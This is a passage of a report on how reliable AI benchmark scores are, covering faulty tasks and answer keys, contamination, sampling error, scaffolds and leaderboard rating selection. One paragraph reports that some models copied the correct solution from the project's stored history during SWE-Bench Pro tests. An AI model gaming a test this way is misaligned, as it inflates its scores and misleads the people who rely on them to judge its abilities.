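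Finer skills also seem to help. In single training runs, the accuracy of SkillEval's choices rose from 64.0% with 50 skills to 67.6% with 500, although the rise was not perfectly steady. The researchers chose the number of skills partly based on such results, so the differences may be smaller on new data.

A developer may care more about the savings than the extra accuracy. In another version, SkillEval chose the cheapest model whose predicted chance of success was above a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, it matched calme's accuracy at 25% of the computing cost. With a threshold of 95%, it was 3.7 points more accurate than calme at 37% of the cost. A method that looked up the ten most similar training questions, without using skills, was more accurate than SkillEval at the lowest costs but never quite reached calme's accuracy.

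All these figures depend on having training questions from the same benchmarks. In the test that left IFEval and MuSR out of training, the models SkillEval chose for IFEval questions answered correctly only 41.0% of the time. Picking models at random would have given 43.7%, and always using the best single model 73.1%. A company whose requests don't resemble any benchmark has no reason to expect the 4.1-point gain.

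Arda and colleagues also count cases in which "weak beats strong". On 723 of the 1,905 questions, at least one model with 13 billion parameters or fewer was right and calme was wrong. They present this as a possible improvement from routing. But calme missed only about 732 questions, so for nearly every question it missed, at least one small model was right.

With thousands of candidates, luck alone could produce much of this. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with four options, the chance that at least one would be right is 99.7%. The 156 cases from MATH are harder to attribute to luck, because a model has to write the answer instead of choosing it, but even there a model that usually fails will sometimes succeed. A router can use a small model's success only if the router can predict it. SkillEval found a correct model for about 78 more questions than calme answered correctly,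 a small fraction of the 723.

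## How many test questions are faulty or already known to the models?

All the profiles described so far depend on the marks models get for individual answers, and those marks can be wrong. A model can lose credit for good work because the test or the answer key is faulty, or gain credit for a solution it remembers from its training data.

SWE-bench Verified has both problems. The best score on it had risen by only six points in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It selected the 138 of 500 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

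The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%), all of which had passed OpenAI's 2024 screening. In 49 of them, the hidden tests were too narrow, so a patch could pass only if it matched details of the human fix that the task description never mentioned. In 26, the tests were too wide, because they also covered behaviour outside the described problem. The other seven had assorted faults.

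One of the narrow cases comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The task is to make pylint's diagrams show the type of each variable. The human fix happened to include a new function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests import it by name. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error.

In one task from the mathematics library sympy, the hidden tests check more than the task description asks for. The human fix repaired three separate faults in one function, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one, a missing root of an equation. In OpenAI's runs, models often repaired that fault but failed the tests for the other two.

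OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362. o3 regularly passed the tests for those 362, so they can't be impossible to pass, but some may be lenient enough to accept a wrong patch.

### Fixes that the models remembered

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one task, from the web framework Django, the tests require an edit_only parameter that the task description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, which it could have learned from the project's release notes.

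OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for contamination. For every task, GPT-5 received the description and the human fix and had 15 turns to get the models to reproduce memorized material. Another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini reproduced details of a task's description and the exact change to the program from the task's identification code alone.

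This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. But OpenAI doesn't say how many, so nobody can subtract the effect from a score. A model might also have solved some of the remembered tasks even if it had never seen them before.

Later scores make memorization harder to dismiss as an explanation. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, leaving only 15 of the 500 tasks unsolved, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. A model that had memorized the human fixes could pass these tasks without guessing. It is also possible that the engineers were too strict in judging some of them faulty, or that the model guessed missing details, as a good programmer can sometimes guess what a maintainer would call a function.

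### The replacement had more faults

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer programming tasks. In July it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and two groups then reviewed them. In the first group, AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the code examined each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. They found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers judged each task, reading the description, the tests and the human fix before the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that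 the filter had passed, so both counts could be too low.

Many of the faults were like those in SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description specified one space but the hidden test expected two. OpenAI also found the opposite fault, where tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

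OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks overall are broken. If broken tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score much above 70%. One model scored 80.3%, passing 587 tasks, so some of the tasks it passed must have been broken. The table shows what follows from each count and from OpenAI's overall estimate.

| Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Broken tasks the model passed | Success on sound tasks |
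|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (agents and researcher) | 531 | At least 56 | 73% to 100% |
| 219 (about 30%) | 512 | At least 75 | 72% to 100% |
| 249 (engineers) | 482 | At least 105 | 70% to 100% |

The range in the last column is wide because the published figures do not show which tasks the model passed. It may have passed every sound task and a third of the broken ones, or every broken task and 72% of the sound ones. Lenient tests explain some of the passes on broken tasks but probably not all, since the agents found lenient tests in about 30 tasks and the engineers in about 69.

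In June, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index because some models had copied the correct solution from the project's stored history during the test, according to The Decoder. The solution was in the test environment, not the training data, so this differs from contamination, but it inflates the score in the same way. When Artificial Analysis substituted another benchmark, OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5 went from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the index's other tests. The new benchmark may suit Codex better, so copying need not account for the whole change.

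### Wrong answers in the answer key

The answer keys of exams such as GPQA Diamond can be wrong. For *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 20 experts, 17 of them with doctorates in relevant fields, reviewed all 198 questions. The researchers marked seven questions (3.5%) as unreliable because the experts disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, an original GPQA reviewer had also expressed doubt. The true number may be higher, since the experts worked from a tidied-up version of each writer's explanation, which could have persuaded them to accept a doubtful answer.

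A model that gave the better answer to all seven questions and matched the key on all the others would score 96.5%, almost exactly GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%. Vals AI has archived its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard because scores are so close to the top. The three leading models there have 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The gap between first and third place is about one and a half questions, so the order could depend on which models match the key on disputed questions.

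The error rate was much higher in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The share was slightly lower in the hardest tier, where it corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems.

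Estimates of the share of faulty answers in a single benchmark can also differ a lot. FutureHouse, a research organization, combined human review with AI analysis and concluded that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong or misleading (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). In a later review of biology, chemistry and health questions commissioned by Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

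In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including their instructions, software environments and grading rules. The model flagged at least one major fault, meaning one that makes a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety.

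When people checked 56 of the major faults by hand, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the 73% rate held for all the major faults, the share of tasks with one would be nearer 19%. But the auditor also misses faults. On Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, it found 14 of 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had fixed independently.

Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed the models' ranking. Removing almost any set of tasks that models often fail would likely raise scores, so the 9.9% does not measure how much the faults had lowered them.

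### How statistics can find a wrong key

Models' answers can show which questions are worth rechecking. Stronger models should match a question's answer key more often than weaker ones, unless the key is wrong. In that case, stronger models will tend to choose the correct option and be marked wrong, while weaker ones will sometimes match the key by luck or by making the same mistake as its author.

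Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turn this into a test. They use a curve with four parameters for each question:

P(match) = c + (d − c) × sigmoid(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the curve. A very weak model matches the answer key with probability c, and an extremely strong one with probability d, which should be close to 1 for a sound question.

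Estimating d directly was unstable, so Land and Bikel fit the curve twice, once with d fixed at 1, which forces the curve to rise with ability, and once with d fixed at 0, which forces it to fall. They measure each fit by the average log probability the curve assigns to the models' actual results. A question is suspect if the falling curve fits better.

Suppose eight models, ordered from weakest to strongest, match a key as follows: yes, no, yes, yes, no, no, no, no. The best a rising curve can do is to stay flat at 3/8, which gives

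(3 × ln 0.375 + 5 × ln 0.625) / 8 = −0.66

A falling curve can start at 0.75 and drop almost to zero after the fourth model, which gives

(3 × ln 0.75 + ln 0.25) / 8 = −0.28

The difference, −0.28 − (−0.66), is 0.38. It is above zero, so somebody should check the key.

Land and Bikel applied the test to seven benchmarks and 114 models, and it flagged 874 of 19,164 questions. Among the 200 with the largest differences, 95% had a wrong answer key, not counting questions on which either answer was defensible. GPT-5.4 made these judgements after reading other models' arguments for and against each key, so an error that leading models share could have gone unnoticed. A simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models missed each question, was right 91.5% of the time. Most of the information therefore comes from the strong models' disagreement with the key, and the curve adds a little.

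The method also needs many different models. When Land and Bikel used all 114 models, 98% of the 100 most suspect questions had wrong keys, but only 71% did when they used seven. A builder with Topaz's five models can't make up for the small number by running each one many times. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated answers from one model do not amount to additional test-takers.

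On GPQA Diamond, the test flagged six of 165 questions. Land and Bikel treat all six as false alarms. They assume that GPQA's answer keys are correct, because only specialists could judge them, and suggest that weak models guessed at random on these questions while stronger ones were misled by a plausible wrong option. One cannot tell from the models' answers alone whether a question has a misleading option or a wrong key. An easy way to learn more would be to check whether any of the six are among the seven questions that the experts in *FindTheFlaws* disputed.

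The evidence for MMLU-Pro is indirect. JudgeBench, a test of how well models judge other models' answers, takes some of its answer keys from MMLU-Pro, and Land and Bikel's method flagged 14 of 97 such items. That 14% is probably well above the rate for MMLU-Pro as a whole, because each JudgeBench item pairs a right answer with a wrong one, so the test favours questions that models sometimes get wrong. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier review of MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, that found errors in 6.49% of the questions.

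Wrong answer keys can also help to detect contamination. A model that works out its answers should usually disagree with a wrong key, whereas one that has memorized the key will agree with it. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the flagged keys 78% of the time on tests of human preferences, compared with 38% for similar models. It is a reward model, which scores other models' answers during their training. Its developers have not released its training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had seen these questions or whether its training had favoured the same habits that produced the wrong keys.

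Another check is to rewrite the questions, since a memorized answer should help less when the question changes. *VeRA* (2026) describes 871 variants of the GPQA Diamond questions. Sixteen models averaged 79.27% on the originals and 79.42% on the variants, which gives no sign of memorization. But *VeRA* does not present this as a test for contamination, because language models checked the variants' answers and the multiple-choice format stayed the same. The average could also hide a problem in one model. GPT-5.1 lost 1.9 points on the variants and MiniMax M2 lost 2.3, though differences of this size could be due to chance.

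### What faults do to a profile

Suppose a tenth of a benchmark's questions are so faulty that no model can get credit for them. Two models that would get 90% and 80% on sound questions then score 81% and 72%. Topaz divides by the top score, and 72/81 equals 80/90, so its profile does not change. ADeLe's scores would change. In the earlier logic-score example, success rates of 70% and 45% would become 63% and 40.5%, and the model's ability would fall from 3.8 to about 3.6.

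Real faults are less evenly spread, but some audits have come close to this pattern. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of 612 medical questions. Most were questions on which the leading models disagreed or that all twelve tested models had missed. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys and raised 136 objections, and a second AI reviewer, told to defend each key, confirmed 125 of them. Removing those 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that one of two tied DeepSeek models moved slightly ahead. Scores also rose after the FrontierMath correction, while the rankings stayed mostly the same, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the company Digital Applied.

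The bigger danger for a profile is that some skills have more faulty questions than others. Imagine a model that solves 90% of sound tasks in every field. If the major faults that Wang and colleagues report really made tasks unsolvable, its raw scores would look like this:

| Field | Tasks with a major fault | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 13.2% | 78% |
| Coding | 14.1% | 77% |
| Tool use and agents | 20.6% | 71% |
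| Science | 25.7% | 67% |
| Medicine | 41.5% | 53% |

A reader would conclude that the model is good at mathematics and poor at medicine, when only the tests differ. Dividing each score by the best score in its field would remove this false pattern. A builder who publishes raw percentages should at least compare each one with the best result on the same benchmark.

Dividing by the top score does not correct for faults that affect only some models. Automatic grading can cause such faults. For example, a program may take the last number in a reply as the answer, which can misgrade a model that often adds a remark after its answer. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place on one benchmark after the faulty items were revised.

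Contamination also affects models unequally, but it raises their scores. If a model can solve 70% of a benchmark's tasks and remembers the solutions to a random tenth of all the tasks, it scores 0.9 × 70 + 10, or 73%. The three extra points raise the model's scores only for the skills that the benchmark counts towards, so the profile shows a strength that the model would not have on new work.

GPT-5.2 has the highest code generation score in Topaz's profiles, 0.992. SWE-bench Verified supplies 37.5% of that score, and the 31 nearly impossible tasks GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points on it. If GPT-5.2 also solved them in the test run that Topaz used, losing credit for all 31 would lower its code score by 0.375 × 6.2/75.4 = 0.031, to 0.961, behind Gemini 3 Pro (0.981) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.974). This calculation is unfair to GPT-5.2, because Claude had also seen some of the fixes and Gemini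 3 Pro may have. A fair correction would need a list of the tasks each model remembered, which OpenAI has not published.

Keeping a benchmark private reduces the risk that models already know its questions, but not always equally for every developer. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems and has the statements and solutions for all but 50 of them. This access does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but it gives outsiders one more explanation to rule out when an OpenAI model leads in mathematics than when a competitor's model does. Results on the 50 held-back problems would be the best evidence.

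Rerunning a contaminated test won't reveal the contamination, because a model that has memorized a fix can produce it every time. The inflated score can also pass Haberman's test for subscores, as can a score distorted by a consistent formatting fault. A real strength in one skill would look the same, so a builder who finds an unusually high score should try the model on new tasks before calling it a strength.

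## How much does a score depend on who runs the test and how?

Two evaluators can give a model the same questions and publish different scores, even if the questions are all sound and the model has never seen them before. Some of the difference is luck. The rest comes from the prompt, the scaffold, the company whose computers run the model, and sometimes the choice of which result to publish.

### Sampling error

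For a model that gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error described earlier is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

The top GPQA Diamond score in Topaz's table, 91.67% of 198 questions, has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. The top score on SWE-bench Verified, 75.4% of 500 tasks, has almost the same error, 1.9 points, despite the larger number of tasks, because the error is greatest for scores near 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. The usual 95% range extends two standard errors on either side of the score, so for the GPQA Diamond score it runs from about 88% to 96%. Halving the error would take four times as many questions.

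Averaging repeated runs of a test can make a score only slightly more precise. Suppose a model always gets 90% of GPQA Diamond's questions right, always misses 6%, and gets the other 4% right half the time. Its average is 92%, and the standard error of a single run is 1.9 points. Averaging 16 runs lowers the standard error only to 1.8 points, because most of it comes from which questions happen to be in the test.

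When two models take the same test, they share some of this luck. Suppose model A solves 40 SWE-bench tasks that model B fails, and B solves 30 that A fails. A leads by 10 tasks out of 500, or 2 percentage points, and the standard error of its lead is √(40 + 30 − 10²/500) / 500, or 1.7 points. Someone who knew only the two totals, both near 75%, would have to treat the errors as independent and would get a standard error of 2.7 points. Either way, a 2-point lead could easily be due to chance.

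The model at the top of a leaderboard probably got there partly by luck, because luck can raise a score as well as ability. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect, known as the winner's curse. Their snapshot of SWE-bench Verified covers 173 models, with two tied for first place at 79.2%. They drew 268 tasks at random from the benchmark's 500, allowing repeats, and ranked the models on those alone. They then measured how far the top model's score on the draw exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. They repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the excess, and multiplied the average by √(268/500) to correct for the smaller test's greater noise.

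The correction was small, at 0.9 points, and lowers the leaders' scores to 78.3%. Leads on this benchmark are also small. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues could not separate the top 13 models with confidence.

They also checked the method by choosing the winner on one half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring it again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The correction assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one large pool. This is doubtful for SWE-bench, where many tasks come from the same few projects, though the estimates changed little under other ways of drawing the tasks.

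Topaz divides every score by the best one, so if the best score is too high by chance, all the other models look slightly worse. If the maximum of 75.4% were 0.9 points too high, a model that scored 60% would get 0.796 instead of 0.805.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

GPQA Diamond is a very simple benchmark, yet evaluators run it in different ways. Epoch AI compared four public programs for running it and found four different prompts. One prompt includes an instruction to think step by step and another doesn't. The programs' default temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, ranges from 0 to 1.

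When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the set-up stayed the same. So there is no good evidence that the prompt mattered here.

Who ran the test and how mattered more for older models. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) found that small changes to multiple-choice tests such as MMLU moved some models by as many as eight places in the ranking. These changes included reordering the options and selecting the model's answer by another method. Prompts may still matter on other tests. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reproduced four benchmarks and found that the prompt's design shifted accuracy by 5 to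 9 points, up on some kinds of task and down on others.

The same paper reports a much larger effect from tools. On MatSciBench, a materials science benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 74% with tools and 38% without them. This is a problem for a profile with fixed skill weights, because the benchmark partly tests tool use for calculations when tools are available, and it tests unaided calculation when they aren't. A profiler can't determine from the questions alone which of these the published score reflects.

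Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. An evaluator can run every model in one standard scaffold, which makes the comparison fairer but may hold some models back. Running each model in a leading product such as Claude Code comes closer to showing what the model can do, but the score then also reflects the work of the product's engineers. A standard scaffold does not fully solve the problem, since the change affected the two models in Epoch AI's example differently.

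Sometimes part of the test does not run. OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks because of technical problems with the other 23. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full benchmark could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the missing tasks it would have solved.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Some of the largest scaffold effects come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules a player has to discover. The non-profit ARC Prize runs it with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for GPT-6 Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls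 how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning effort setting hardly affects the score with the adapter, but it moves the score by 45 points with the standard scaffold, where low effort does worse than none. A study of reasoning effort would therefore reach different conclusions depending on which scaffold it used.

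Whether models are run in the standard scaffold or with the adapter can also change which company is ahead. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard scaffold with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. Someone building skill profiles from the highest of these figures for each model would move Claude from first to last, but only because Claude's figure would come from the standard scaffold and the other two from the adapter.

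OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol improved once it could retain its reasoning and condense old material. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official scaffold, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own. ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard set-up, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. Using the same set-up is only fair if it suits every model about equally well, and The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize's relied on an older type of interface that lacked some features.

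ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. The adapter score is more useful to a company that plans to use OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own interface, and the standard score is more useful to someone comparing models from several companies.

### The company that runs the model

Evaluators rarely run large models on their own machines. They send the questions to a provider, which may be the model's developer or, for open models, one of many hosting companies. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else the same, and every model's score varied by provider.

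Many of the causes were unrelated to what the model knew. Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived, and others returned empty or unfinished answers. Several capped answers at a shorter length than they advertised. The larger version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens to complete GPQA Diamond properly, and some providers capped answers below that. One service did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

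In this experiment, Epoch AI marked a question wrong if the request still failed after three retries. If 10 of the 198 requests fail this way, a model that would have scored 80% loses about 4 points. Epoch AI normally clears such errors before it reports a score, so the experiment shows what could happen to a less careful evaluator. The risk is greatest just after a model's release, when providers are still fixing faults and demand for scores is high. Scores for GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, varied noticeably more than those for the established Qwen3.

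The interface can change a score even when every request succeeds. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the common one modelled on OpenAI's. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Both companies benefit from the higher score, but a faulty or outdated connection can lower a score.

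### Do developers inflate their own scores?

There is little sign on GPQA Diamond that developers use their wide choice of settings to raise their own models' scores. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight leading models of 2024 and 2025 with its own runs, and none of the differences was statistically significant. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The widest gap in a developer's favour was for Llama 4 Maverick, where the developer reported 69.8% and Epoch AI measured 67.0%.

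This test could have missed a modest exaggeration by developers. Epoch AI's standard errors, between 2.0 and 3.2 points, include chance variation from which questions are in the benchmark. The developers used the same questions, so that variation should affect both scores alike. One of the eight published scores came from an outside evaluator because Mistral had not released its own. Six of the seven scores that developers reported were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. Chance could explain this difference, and even if it is real, it would add only 0.003 to a model's factual knowledge score in Topaz.

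The agreement is reassuring for simple question-and-answer tests, but we can't assume it holds for SWE-bench or ARC-AGI-3, where two honest evaluators can get scores that differ much more because they used different scaffolds.

### From a benchmark error to a skill score

Topaz's formula makes it easy to follow an error into a profile. An error in a benchmark score changes a skill score by

benchmark's share of the skill × error / top score

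If Epoch AI's 11% for GPT-5 means 11 percentage points, a scaffold effect of that size on SWE-bench Verified would shift the code generation score by 0.375 × 11/75.4, or 0.055. The same benchmark also counts towards tool use and logic, so those scores would move in the same direction:

| Skill | Share of SWE-bench Verified | Shift from 11 points | Spread among the three strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
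| Code generation | 37.5% | 0.055 | 0.018 |
| Logical reasoning | 15.1% | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Tool use | 23.1% | 0.034 | 0.139 |

In code generation, the shift in scores is three times the gap between the highest and lowest scores of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In tool use, it is only a quarter of the gap, so GPT-5.2's score there would still be low. If one model leads in all three skills, those leads may not be three separate pieces of evidence, because a single favourable scaffold could have produced all of them.

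Okamoto and colleagues took most of their scores from a single tester, Vals AI, which should make a difference of 11 points between the leading models less likely, but sampling error remains. The standard error of 1.9 points on SWE-bench Verified becomes 0.010 in the code score. If LiveCodeBench had a standard error of 1 point, it would contribute 0.007. Independent errors combine as the root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.012 for one model and 0.017 for the difference between two. The true figure for the difference is probably somewhat lower because the models attempt the same tasks. The first and third models differ by 0.018, or about one standard error, which is too little to rank them.

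The router's choices can be just as sensitive to small changes in scores. When cost is ignored, Topaz assigns the technical diagnosis step to Claude Opus 4.5, whose match score is less than 0.003 higher than Gemini 3 Pro's. Each point on SWE-bench Verified adds about 0.001 to Claude's match score, through logic and tool use combined. If Claude had solved 13 fewer of the benchmark's 500 tasks, a drop of 2.6 points, the step would have gone to Gemini.

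### Publishing the best of many ratings

Arena's ratings have sampling error too, since they depend on a limited number of votes. A developer can exploit this error by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the highest-rated one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that this was possible on Arena, which did not require developers to publish results for the versions they dropped. From battles they collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private models from Meta, tested shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories.

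To see how much a second entry helps, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

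LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. It also points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the 17-point difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer who is allowed to discard the lower rating gains from noise even when the copies are equally good.

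Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree mainly about how much a developer gains by testing several versions of a model. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best rating by about 50 points, while a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions. LMArena objects that the size of this gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions' ratings vary. Its own analysis, which started from real votes, found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

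A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure for luck alone. By the chess formula, a rating from n votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 347/√n, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. If all the versions are equally good, the highest rating will on average exceed the true one by 0.56 standard errors (about 4 points) with two versions, 1.54 (10 points) with ten, 2.0 (13 points) with 27 and 2.25 (14 points) with 50. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require far fewer votes, or versions that really differ in how much voters like them.

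If a company's versions really differ in quality, LMArena sees nothing wrong with the company choosing the best one, because it considers helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's purpose. The published rating would then be accurate for the version that voters saw. But a company that can enter only one version can finish behind a company whose models are weaker on average. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard is not guaranteed to be the one customers can use.

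The effect of luck also fades gradually as new votes arrive. Suppose a version gained 11 points by luck in 3,000 votes and the site keeps counting those votes. After n new votes, about 11 × 3,000 / (3,000 + n) of those points remain, which is 6.6 after 2,000 votes and 1.1 after 27,000. In its reply, LMArena announced that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after the release. On these assumptions, over half of the lucky points would remain when the label was removed, and a model whose developer had tested only ten versions would never get the label. Counting only votes cast after the release would remove the problem. LMArena also promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several versions, and to mark retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models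 that the site had quietly stopped showing to voters, compared with 47 on its official list.

Frequent testing also benefits a developer by providing more of the requests that Arena's visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. The researchers also trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style requests. Its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. Even so, a model could improve on Arena-style requests this way without becoming a better writer in general.

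By choosing the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each, a developer could expect to gain 13 rating points by luck. In Topaz, TextArena supplies 63.6% of the writing score, and its top rating is 1481, so 13 extra points would add 0.636 × 13/1481, or 0.006. That increase is small partly because Topaz divides by a rating with an arbitrary zero, but it is larger than GPT-5.2's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 in writing, which is only 0.002. The gap between Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick is less likely to be due to luck, because it corresponds to about 49 rating points, nearly four times the expected gain.

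## What must be published for an outsider to check a profile?

An outsider has to know which rating and which scaffold went into a profile before they can allow for a lucky rating or a different scaffold. What else they need depends on the check. Repeating the arithmetic requires about a page of numbers, re-running the tests requires a full description of the set-up, and challenging the skill labels requires the questions, or at least a good sample of them.

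### Repeating the arithmetic

For this check, the builder of a profile has to publish:

- every raw score, with its source, its date, and the exact model and benchmark version
- the skill weights and any other constants in the formula
- the rule for missing scores, with a mark beside each score that the rule supplied
- the code, or a formula complete enough to replace it

Topaz covers five models and ten benchmarks, so its raw scores would fit in a table of 50 numbers. Okamoto and colleagues print the ten maximum scores, but for the individual models' scores they name only four websites and the month, February 2026. Where a model appeared on several leaderboards, they took the most recent score. An outsider can't repeat that choice later, because websites replace old scores. The most recent score may also come from a less comparable set-up than an older one.

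An outsider can recover some of the missing scores from the published profiles. The summarization score depends only on SearchArena, so it gives a model's SearchArena rating. The writing score then gives the TextArena rating. With those two known, the scores for code, tool use and instruction following form three equations in which the only unknowns are the LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench Verified and BFCL scores. The table compares the resulting LiveCodeBench scores with the ones on Vals AI's website. Rounding in the profiles can shift the scores in the first column by up to 0.4 points.

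| Model | LiveCodeBench score implied by the profile | Score on Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.3% | 86.41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.2% | 85.36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.2% | 47.25% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.2% | 31.82% |

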